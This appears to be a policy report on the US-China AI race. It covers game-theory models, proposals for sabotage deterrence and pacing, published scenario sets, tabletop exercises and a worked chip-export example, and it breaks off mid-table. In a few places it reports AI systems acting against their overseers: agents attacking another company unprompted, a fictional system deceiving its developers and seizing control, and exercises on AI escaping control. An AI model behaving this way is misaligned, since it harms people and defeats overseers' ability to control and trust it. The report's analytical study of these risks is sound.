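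In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the assumption that safety slows development, and argues that clear rules can help developers by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this question is about environmental regulation, so it is weak evidence about laboratories that delay a training run. Abiri's stronger argument is that giving up safeguards to extend a lead gains very little if the lead disappears within months.

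### Fearon's commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now rather than face it later from a weaker position.

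Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, and its losses from fighting would equal 15 per cent of the value of what is in dispute. Fighting now is worth 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. If the state expects only 0.40 from bargaining later, after its rival has built more powerful AI, it has a motive to strike.

The motive is sensitive to the numbers:

- **Doubt about the rival's project.** If the project fails, suppose the state can still expect 0.70 from bargaining. Striking is then better only if it thinks the project has more than an even chance of success.
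- **The cost of war.** Once the cost passes 0.30, fighting is worth less than 0.40 and the motive disappears. A war that risked nuclear retaliation would cost far more than that.
- **Concessions now.** The rival could offer the state everything in dispute today. Even that would not be enough if what happens after the shift makes up more than three quarters of the total value at stake.

A full-scale preventive war between nuclear powers therefore looks irrational in almost every version of the example. But a state might still have a motive to attack and stop one data centre if it expected its own losses to be small.

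Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Both sides could expect to win a war, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. But Rendall and colleagues also think that AGI could help governments monitor agreements and make binding commitments, which would reduce the problem Fearon describes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing that faster AGI development could make relations more stable.

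Better information about the other side makes war through miscalculation less likely, but in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman it also makes developers less careful. Two governments that wanted to reduce both risks would have to share more about their safety measures and intentions than about how close each was to a breakthrough.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to turn the motive to strike into a source of stability. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this,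 none would make the attempt.

The proposal doesn't require trust, and it describes things governments might do anyway. It recommends that they make their intentions clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat of sabotage is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A bid for dominance could look like ordinary commercial research, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Suppose a rival has a 70 per cent chance of noticing the bid in time and a 60 per cent chance of stopping it if it does. The bid would then succeed 58 per cent of the time, and a government that valued sole control highly would accept those odds. Failure might also set it back only some months, since it could rebuild the data centre and restore the model from a copy. Both sides would expect sabotage and so would hide and disperse their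 projects, which would make the next bid harder to notice.

Escalation is a further danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government might attack because it believed it could keep the war limited, but it could be wrong. In Root's first game, mutual sabotage is the bad equilibrium and leaves both countries worse off than cooperation would.

Researchers at RAND have suggested alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing the United States to avoid disaster however the race turns out, instead of trying to win it or slow it down. This would include developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

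Resilience directly addresses the commitment problem. If a state knew it could come second and still defend itself, its expected value from later bargaining might be 0.60 instead of 0.40, which would make striking, at 0.55, the worse choice. The state could build resilience on its own, without detecting others' secret projects or believing their promises, so resilience is more dependable than threatening sabotage.

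### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence fails on its own assumptions. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack it. The United States could avoid that danger only if China did not understand the stakes, which contradicts the supporters' own assumption; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for a project of that size; or if China thought it could win the race itself, in which case the United States might lose.

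By the same reasoning, an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and anyone who controlled it could overturn American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, as in the second table.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions. It has much less force against the more common American view that the country needs a general lead in technology, and Katzke and Futerman accept that such a lead does not require a race to superintelligence. Their hope for verification also looks weaker than it did in 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but commercial models for office work and programming now also speed up AI research.

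### Could self-interest support a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues ask when each country would stop for selfish reasons. Their model has a leader and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. Four variables determine the result:

- **Δ**, the gap in capability between the two.
- **W**, the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- **C**, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where a C of 1 means that it is as bad as a safe win is good.
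- **σ**, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

The model sets the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent for racing and zero for pausing. Depending on the variables, the two countries end up in one of four "worlds": both pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater.

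A simplified version shows how the thresholds arise. Suppose the countries are level and the winner takes everything. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time.

When the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is better if C is above 1.5. When the rival races, pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C is above 7.5. Both countries therefore race if C is below 1.5, pause only if each trusts the other to pause if C is between 1.5 and 7.5, and pause whatever the other does if C is above 7.5.

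How easy a moratorium looks in this example depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. Human extinction would surely be more than 7.5 times as bad as winning is good, but with a 5 per cent risk the thresholds rise to 6.5 and 27.5. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys of researchers, and note that it covers a wider range of catastrophes than extinction, for which median forecasts are often around 5 per cent. An analyst who uses the higher risk should therefore not treat every catastrophe it includes as being as bad as extinction.

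The governments' beliefs about the risk matter more than the risk itself. As evidence that fear is growing, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Most of this evidence comes from Western researchers and voters, so it reveals little about what the Chinese leadership thinks. Two of the paper's writers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. A third, Leonard Dung, also wrote the Rendall paper with two colleagues, so the two papers should not count as independent support.

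The paper refutes the claim that a moratorium is always against a country's interests. Whether a moratorium now would serve America's or China's interests depends on risk estimates that differ several-fold.

### What a lead can buy

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a two-year lead might allow the United States to spend six months on safety, while a country level with its rival would not have that option.

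On 30 November 2026 he proposed requiring laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build the next one. The simplest way to estimate the effect on the lead is to treat each wait as a complete stop while the rival keeps its pace. The table starts from the eight-month lag that CAISI measured in the spring and the three-month lag of early December. Negative numbers mean the rival is ahead.

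| Starting lead | After one wait | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5 to 6 months | 2 to 4 months | −1 to 2 months |
| 3 months | 0 to 1 month | −3 to −1 months | −6 to −3 months |

One wait would leave most of an eight-month lead, but three would use up most or all of it. A single 90-day wait would use up all of a three-month lead.

These figures overstate the delay, because a laboratory could keep doing research with its older models during the wait. If the new model would make research 25 per cent faster, a 90-day wait sets the laboratory back by only about 18 days. If it would double the speed, the setback is 45 days, or about four and a half months over three waits. The rule therefore delays a laboratory most when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when a slowdown is most useful. The rival advances partly by copying the leader, so slowing the leader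 would slow the rival a little too.

Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On the same assumptions, this delays the company by about three to seven days per model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from far more powerful AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

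The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that laboratories can make good use of a delay, though the number does not show how serious the issues were.

### The dispute over pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slowing AI development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating among democracies and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

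Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. After the second essay, he also called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* as saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses use cannot.

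His first objection treats the matter as a choice for one company. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down alone loses ground and leaves the race almost as fast as before. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, and that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Sacks still has a point, since Anthropic has shown that a company can delay a model by itself. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

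The objection about costs depends on which models the law would cover. Parekh's summary of the second essay describes audits of frontier models and a power to block those that become too capable without matching safeguards. A law limited to frontier models would not cover most small custom ones, but it would still favour Anthropic over a new competitor about to reach the threshold.

Other critics raise objections that, unlike these two, concern China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the plan would help China and agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute has said that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

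Amodei largely accepts this argument against a complete stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. For a milder slowdown, he relies on export controls to protect the American lead.

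This will probably not be enough. He wrote in September that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but in December the United States led by only about three months. Washington might achieve a 12-month lead if its controls on chips and copying worked well, but even that could cover only the lower end of his range, and the safety work would use up the whole lead. If safety needs that long, the United States has to get most of the time from an agreement with China.

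### The case for an agreement with China

If both countries slow down equally, neither loses ground. They could then wait far longer than any lead would allow.

Beijing would have reason to hesitate, because a freeze would hold it in second place. Suppose China values mutual restraint at 1.5 instead of 3 in the second table. It would then race even if it were sure the United States would hold back, because racing alone is worth 2. Washington would have to offer China something worth more than 0.5 to change that, and advanced chips are an obvious candidate. But Amodei wants coordination with export controls unchanged, which rules out the concession Beijing would probably value most.

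A freeze would also be hard to verify. Inspectors could find the largest data centres from their size and electricity use, but even a much smaller site, such as Huawei's at Horinger, could in theory train some frontier models in about five weeks. A freeze would therefore have to cover many such sites, and inspectors would need to know what the chips in them were doing. Both governments would probably resist giving inspectors that access, because it could reveal military work or commercial secrets.

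A smaller agreement would be easier to reach. The two governments have already agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, and on sharing test methods. These measures do not slow anyone down, but they could make each side think the other is more likely to keep a larger promise later.

### How regime type enters the models

China's political system affects these games through the payoffs and each side's beliefs, not as a separate variable.

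Losing looks worse to a government that fears the other side's values. In the second table, a government that holds back while the other races gets 0. If Americans expected to live under Chinese domination in that case, they might value the outcome at −3. Holding back would then make sense only if they thought China was more than 80 per cent likely to hold back too, rather than more than 50 per cent. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the same fear raises e, which lowers the leader's safety.

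Chinese leaders can have the same fear. Katzke and Futerman quote an essay in which Amodei hoped democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to end the Party's rule.

Secrecy makes promises harder to check. China has no independent press or courts that might expose a hidden project, so a Chinese project would be less likely to leak than an American one. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Under a 1987 treaty that allowed on-site inspections, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. An authoritarian government can therefore keep an agreement that others can check, but an AI training run is much harder to detect than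 a radar.

Verification helps because it gives the side being cheated time to react. If Washington could detect cheating early enough to limit its loss, holding back while China raced might be worth 0.5 instead of 0. The chance of Chinese restraint that Washington needed to justify holding back would then fall from one half to one third.

It is less clear which government's promises are more credible. Fearon argued in the 1990s that a democratic leader's public threats are more credible because voters punish leaders who back down. But a new president can abandon a predecessor's agreement, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Chinese policy depends on fewer people, so it can be steadier for years and then change without warning.

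### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, each with a single will. Real decisions also involve companies, officials and armed forces whose interests differ, and a laboratory may race when its government would prefer restraint. American companies compete mainly with one another, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not stop them from racing unless the American government enforced it at home.

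The models also tend to assume that both sides know which game they are playing. But if Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use, it may not see itself as choosing between racing and holding back.

Most of them assume the race has a finish line, although a lead in AI may bring only gradual gains. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

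The models conflict on whether a larger American lead is safer. Anthropic wants a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race", and the formula s = Δ/e supports this, because a larger lead allows more safety. But Fearon's argument implies that a quickly growing lead gives the rival a reason to strike before it is too late. Washington would be safest with a large lead that did not threaten China's survival, but it is unclear how it could convince Beijing that its lead posed no such threat. Payoff tables also leave out misunderstanding, anger and fatigue, which is one reason governments run exercises with human players.

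## Building scenarios and playing them out

Officials have to choose a policy before they know which beliefs about the rival are right, but they can test the policy by asking how it would do in several possible futures. A scenario describes one such future in detail, to test decisions rather than to forecast. In an exercise, people play officials or company heads and make the decisions themselves. Both methods suit AI because the spread between plausible futures is "unusually large", as OpenAI noted in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*.

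### From a decision to a set of futures

Most ways of writing scenarios come down to five steps:

1. Fix the decision to be tested and the date by which it matters.
2. Choose the few uncertainties that would change the decision most.
3. Combine them into a small number of distinct futures.
4. Write each future as a chain of causes that starts from today.
5. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving.

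A good starting question is about a specific decision, such as "Should Congress stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad?", because the analyst can work out from it which facts matter and how far ahead to look. "How will AI change relations with China?" is a poor starting point, since an analyst can write interesting futures about it for months without helping anyone choose. The usual mistake at this step is to begin with the answer. An organisation that already favours a policy can easily write one future in which the government adopts it and prospers, and another in which it doesn't and suffers.

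An uncertainty belongs in a scenario only if it could change the decision. For example, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts superintelligence with AI that is brilliant at some tasks but eventually hits limits. If superintelligence is coming, even a narrow lead could be decisive and might justify enormous spending on frontier models, but if AI is going to hit limits, the money would do more good spent on adoption. Analysts often choose uncertainties they can measure instead, or leave out those that seem strange. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning about a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

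Five uncertainties with three possible values each give 243 combinations. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, narrowed their combinations to five scenarios using morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible values of each uncertainty and discard combinations that contradict themselves. A quicker method is to put two uncertainties on the axes of a two-by-two grid, which gives four futures, but this works badly if the uncertainties are correlated. For example, crossing "China has many chips" with "China has good models" would probably leave two of the four cells almost empty.

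The story should let a reader check each cause. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a long scenario by five forecasters and writers, does this well in a passage on theft. Chinese spies think they can steal the leading American company's model, but perhaps only once, because the company will then tighten its security. Beijing must therefore choose between stealing the present model and waiting for a better one. A reader can doubt that the theft would work, or that security would tighten afterward, without rejecting the whole story.

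Detail also makes a story feel more likely, although each added condition makes it less likely. In one of the futures in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team, China takes the lead after a relaxation of export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. If each had a one-in-three chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 4 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a slowdown might make Washington more eager to sell chips, but a lot would still have to happen within two years.

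A useful sign appears early, is visible to outsiders, and is much more likely in one future than in the others. "China invests heavily in AI" is a poor sign because it fits almost every future. Analysts should also write down a threshold and a date, or they will be tempted to decide afterwards that the sign has appeared.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues at RAND drafted their scenarios from published research and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They chose futures for their impact rather than their probability, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. The scenarios differ in whether several actors develop AGI in a close race or one actor leads, and in who gains.

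| | United States gains | Its rivals gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leader | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

"Cold War 2" is the scenario closest to the present rivalry. AGI remains so expensive that only the United States and China can afford to build it, and neither stops the other from doing so, so they end up with roughly equal systems. Both put AI into drones, submarines and cyber weapons, and both try to make other countries depend on their technology. Taiwan and the South China Sea become more dangerous because an automated system might start a fight that neither government wanted, and the rivalry makes it hard to agree on safety. RAND's researchers class this scenario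 as a gain for America's rivals because the United States has lost its previous advantage.

In "The New '90s", American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI is better at finding flaws in software than at repairing them, so the government takes direct control of development instead of letting the technology spread. Foreign developers trail by more than a year in building AGI and by years in using it. American systems speed up research in biology, materials and manufacturing, and the United States regains something like the dominance it had after the Soviet collapse. The scenario also depends on AGI being safe and society coping with the disruption.

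The researchers acknowledge that their axes are not fully independent. A bigger problem is that "who gains" is an outcome rather than a cause. An analyst can count the companies near the frontier today but can't yet see who will gain, and so has to look for the reasons within each scenario. "The New '90s" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" begin in much the same way, with a growing American lead and a China short of chips. In the second, Beijing fears permanent decline and threatens Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic pressure. The two scenarios differ mainly in how Beijing reacts, so an official who wants the first should watch for signs of the second, such as Chinese preparations for a blockade.

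### OpenAI's four futures and Anthropic's two

OpenAI's four scenarios cover two years and depend on compute and adoption. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* reproduces the chart of these scenarios, which measures both from the American side. In "America's AI Century", the United States leads on both. In "The US Standard", American data centre construction slows, but American companies still win customers through trust, innovation and alliances. In "China's AI+ World", American compute keeps growing, but other countries choose Chinese systems that are cheaper and easier to adapt. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", China leads in chips, models and adoption.

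The four scenarios are useful because they separate having chips from having customers. OpenAI recommends monitoring China's progress towards its own supply of compute, each side's market share by country, and domestic adoption. But it gives no thresholds, so readers could disagree about which future the same figures point to. In a commentary on *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, a blogger writing from a Chinese perspective gave a 40 per cent probability to "China's AI+ World" and 25, 20 and 15 per cent to the others. These add up to 100 per cent, which treats the four futures as the only possible ones, a claim OpenAI did not make. The blogger also did not explain how the probabilities were chosen.

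Anthropic wrote its two scenarios to support particular policies, and says so. In the first, Washington tightens chip controls, curbs distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China sells AI to only a narrow group of autocracies. In the second, Washington either does not act or loosens its controls, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China adopts AI faster, its hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world.

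In the introduction to its paper, Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America", but China never does so in the scenario. In model quality alone, the second scenario also resembles the present, since the best Chinese model was about three months behind in early December 2026. China's success in using and selling its models would be new.

Anthropic's two scenarios also vary chip controls, distillation, adoption and exports together. All four go well in one scenario and badly in the other, so a reader can't tell which policy produced which result. Neither scenario covers the possibility that Washington tightens its controls and China still keeps up through better methods, or that Washington does little and the lead grows because AI speeds up American research.

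### The CNAS phases and the two endings of *AI 2027*

CNAS describes four phases instead of separate futures:

- Both countries are pursuing AGI.
- One is on the cusp of it.
- One has it and the other does not.
- Both have it.

The framework is helpful because analysts can use it to consider what each government would have to decide in each phase, and because it allows for China to be the leading country. It covers years or decades. CNAS warns that the phases could be hard to separate if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

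If the United States reached AGI first and China trailed by as much as it did in early December, the United States would have about three months to use its advantage before China had AGI too. With the shorter of the leads that Anthropic wants, it would have about a year.

*AI 2027* is meant as a prediction. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI does more and more of the company's research. In autumn 2027, researchers find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, while a Chinese competitor is close behind. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system. In the race ending, they keep using it, and the AI gains control and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, they restrict the system and build a more transparent one. The United States later reaches a deal with China, but a small committee holds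 enormous power. The story is the same in both versions until the committee decides, so a reader can see what the decision is supposed to change.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later variant of the story, changes two main assumptions and a few smaller ones. It keeps the original dates to avoid confusing the analysis with too many changes at once.

Concrete predictions can be useful even when they are wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that China would have about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Estimates available that spring put the share at about 9 per cent inside China and 14 per cent with rented chips included. In the scenario, Beijing also nationalised AI research and began moving its best researchers and most of its new chips into one project, but nobody has reported anything of the kind. The scenario was more accurate on the speed of AI research.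 It predicted that AI would triple the pace of improvement in the leading company's methods by January 2027, and Cotra's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was two to three times the earlier pace.

The writers thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, which published the story, shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's writers now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a good deal. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

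The five sets answer different questions:

| Set | What separates the futures | Horizon | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues, July 2025 | Number of developers, and who gains | Long run, no date | To widen officials' thinking |
| *AI Global Scenario-Planning* | American compute and adoption | Two years | To show what to monitor |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Whether Washington acts | 2028 | To support policies |
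| CNAS, August 2026 | Who has AGI | Years or decades | To identify choices in each phase |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Whether the leading company slows down | About five years | To predict accurately |

### What two scenarios leave out

A pair of scenarios is easy to remember and easy to use in an argument, but the reader is left to assume that everything else lies between them. Four important futures do not lie between Anthropic's two:

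| Future | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A Chinese lead | "Authoritarian Advantage", "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", and the CNAS phase in which one country has AGI |
| Joint restraint | "The Corked Bottle", though both countries cheat, and the late deal in the slowdown ending |
| Loss of control | "The AGI Coup" and the race ending |
| A stall in progress | None of the five sets |

Each of these scenarios would change the advice. If China led, controls on American chips would matter less, and Washington would need either to defend itself against systems it could not match or to steal the technology, as CNAS recommends preparing to do. If both governments were willing to slow down, the most urgent task would be to find ways to check that each was keeping to an agreement. Anthropic supports talks on safety but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead, so its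 first scenario includes Chinese cooperation only on American terms.

In Anthropic's first scenario, the good one, finance, health care and much of the world economy use American AI. If people lost control of that AI, this scenario could become the worst one, because a fault in it would do more damage than it would if several countries used different systems.

A stall in AI progress would also erase most of the lead, because the follower would keep catching up after the leader had stopped. Countries would then gain mainly by using models that everybody had. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes such a stall in its "Plateau" scenario, in which models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors and a shortage of data limits progress. Progress did not slow that early, but it could still stall later, and a government that had spent everything on frontier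 models would be poorly prepared. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years.

### What changes when people play

One writer or team controls every character in a written scenario, so the characters do only what the writers thought of. Players in a tabletop exercise do things a writer might not think of, because they misread each other, quarrel within their own team and run out of time. A written scenario can cover ten years and a reader can check every line, while a short game covers a few decisions. The two methods work well together, and *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

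Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game about an AI race between the United States and China. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules the next year. Teams play the two governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Players have included students, researchers, officials and company staff. Its facilitators have analysed 43 games played over four years.

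Races between the teams repeatedly made the simulated world unstable, sometimes well before anyone had the most powerful AI. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team with poor security could have its advantage stolen. States that were falling behind tended to start conflicts, as one would expect from Fearon's commitment problem. Players also tended to portray China as careful about safety, which conflicts with the common American view that Beijing will cut any corner to win.

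The last two findings are only indirect evidence about governments. A losing team in a game has little to protect and knows that nobody will die, so it may attack more readily than a real government would. Players representing China may have been cautious because they reasonably believed that the Party fears technology it cannot control, or because they were worried about AI themselves. Still, the findings show that intelligent people in the position of a trailing state can reason their way to war within an afternoon, and that analysts should not assume Chinese recklessness without evidence.

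### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs shorter games in which all the players are on the American side. They act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet members and senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, staff present options, and the players recommend a course of action. According to RAND's Rich Girven, by October 2025 RAND had run 52 games based on nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players per game. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

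The game most relevant to a near-peer is "Two Moonshots". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

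Players could not verify either claim, and they spent much of the discussion on how a government might. They wanted officials who could judge quickly whether AGI had arrived and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Many recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. Knowing the usual costs would also have helped, because the $200 billion imagined for the Chinese programme is less than a third of what the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

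Players divided over their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a durable advantage favoured aggressive action, even at some risk to stability between the United States and China, and wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Because all of them had the same intelligence reports, better information about Chinese spending would not have settled the argument, though better evidence on the advantage of being first might have.

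Other exercises cover crises in which China is not the main problem:

- **Loss of control.** Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of a crisis in which AI escapes human control.
- **An AI-designed virus.** Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten games with 119 participants, in which an accidental release causes a pandemic.
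- **Criminal hacking.** Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France in the role of a cabinet. Criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

"Two Moonshots" has no Chinese team, and the designers decide in advance what Beijing does. So the game can show how Americans might respond to a Chinese crash programme, but not how Beijing would react in turn. CNAS recommends an exercise on stopping China from developing AGI. That exercise would need players on both sides, preferably including people who know how Chinese officials argue with one another.

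### Why a game does not give a probability

If all six groups in a game recommended sabotage, that would not show that Washington would almost certainly choose it. Even if the groups were a random sample of possible players, six identical results would be compatible with other groups choosing differently up to 39 per cent of the time (0.61 to the sixth power is about 5 per cent). With 43 identical results, the figure falls to about 7 per cent, but it still applies only to similar players in a similar game.

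The designers also fix the starting point. All six runs of "Two Moonshots" included a Chinese crash programme because RAND wrote one into the script. Outsiders have found no sign of a real one. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". A game can show that a line of reasoning is possible, including one that no official had considered. If several groups independently make the same mistake, such as assuming that a company's claim about AGI must be true, a government can correct it before a real crisis.

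Organisers could learn more by randomly assigning groups to versions of a scenario that differ in one fact. Half the groups might hear that China was three months behind and half that it was 12 months behind. If the first half recommended sabotage much more often, the shorter lag would probably be the reason. The result would still only show how players reason, but it would be much stronger evidence than a facilitator's impression.

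### A worked example

Suppose that early in 2027 a Senate adviser has to recommend whether Congress should stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The House bill on this will lapse in early January unless the Senate passes it first. The adviser decides to look ahead to the end of 2028.

The two uncertainties are the size of the lag and the speed of adoption. A short lag is three months, about where it stood in early December and the low end of the three to six months that the AI Futures Project expected. A long lag is 12 months. On the other axis, either America or China puts a new capability to use nine months faster than its rival does. Adding the lag to the difference in adoption gives a country's lead in actual use:

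| | America adopts faster | China adopts faster |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 3 months | Rented parity: America leads by 12 months | Factory lead: China leads by 6 months |
| Lag of 12 months | Open road: America leads by 21 months | Idle lead: America leads by 3 months |

The axes are not quite independent, because a shortage of chips could both lengthen the lag and slow Chinese adoption. "Idle lead" is therefore probably the least likely cell, but it is possible enough to keep. Each cell needs a story and a sign:

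- **Rented parity.** Chinese laboratories train on chips they rent in South-East Asia and keep up with the frontier, but they lack chips at home to serve everyone. American companies already keep their data in the cloud and add AI to it quickly. *Sign:* Chinese laboratories match new American models within three months but ration their use or raise prices.
- **Factory lead.** Chinese laboratories keep up in the same way, and small, cheap models spread through factories and local government. American hospitals and utilities wait for lawyers, budgets and power connections. *Sign:* a larger share of Chinese than American manufacturers report measurable savings from AI.
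- **Open road.** AI speeds up American research, companies stop most distillation, and American cloud companies stop serving Chinese laboratories of their own accord. American businesses adopt the new models quickly. *Sign:* two Chinese flagship models in a row trail by more than nine months on tests with secret questions.
- **Idle lead.** American laboratories pull ahead in the same way but keep their best models for their own research, while China puts year-old models into everything. *Sign:* outside evaluators find American laboratories' internal models far ahead of the ones on sale, while Chinese take-up keeps growing.

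The adviser then tests the ban in each future. Rented chips make up about 1 million of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If a ban removed three quarters of them, China's total would fall by about 27 per cent. Compute for the largest training runs is growing 4.2-fold a year, so this would set China back a little under three months. The adviser adds three months to the lag in the two futures where Chinese laboratories train on rented chips, and one month in the other two, where the cloud companies have already stopped most of the renting.

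| Future | Lead in use without the ban | Lead in use with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Rented parity | America, 12 months | America, 15 months |
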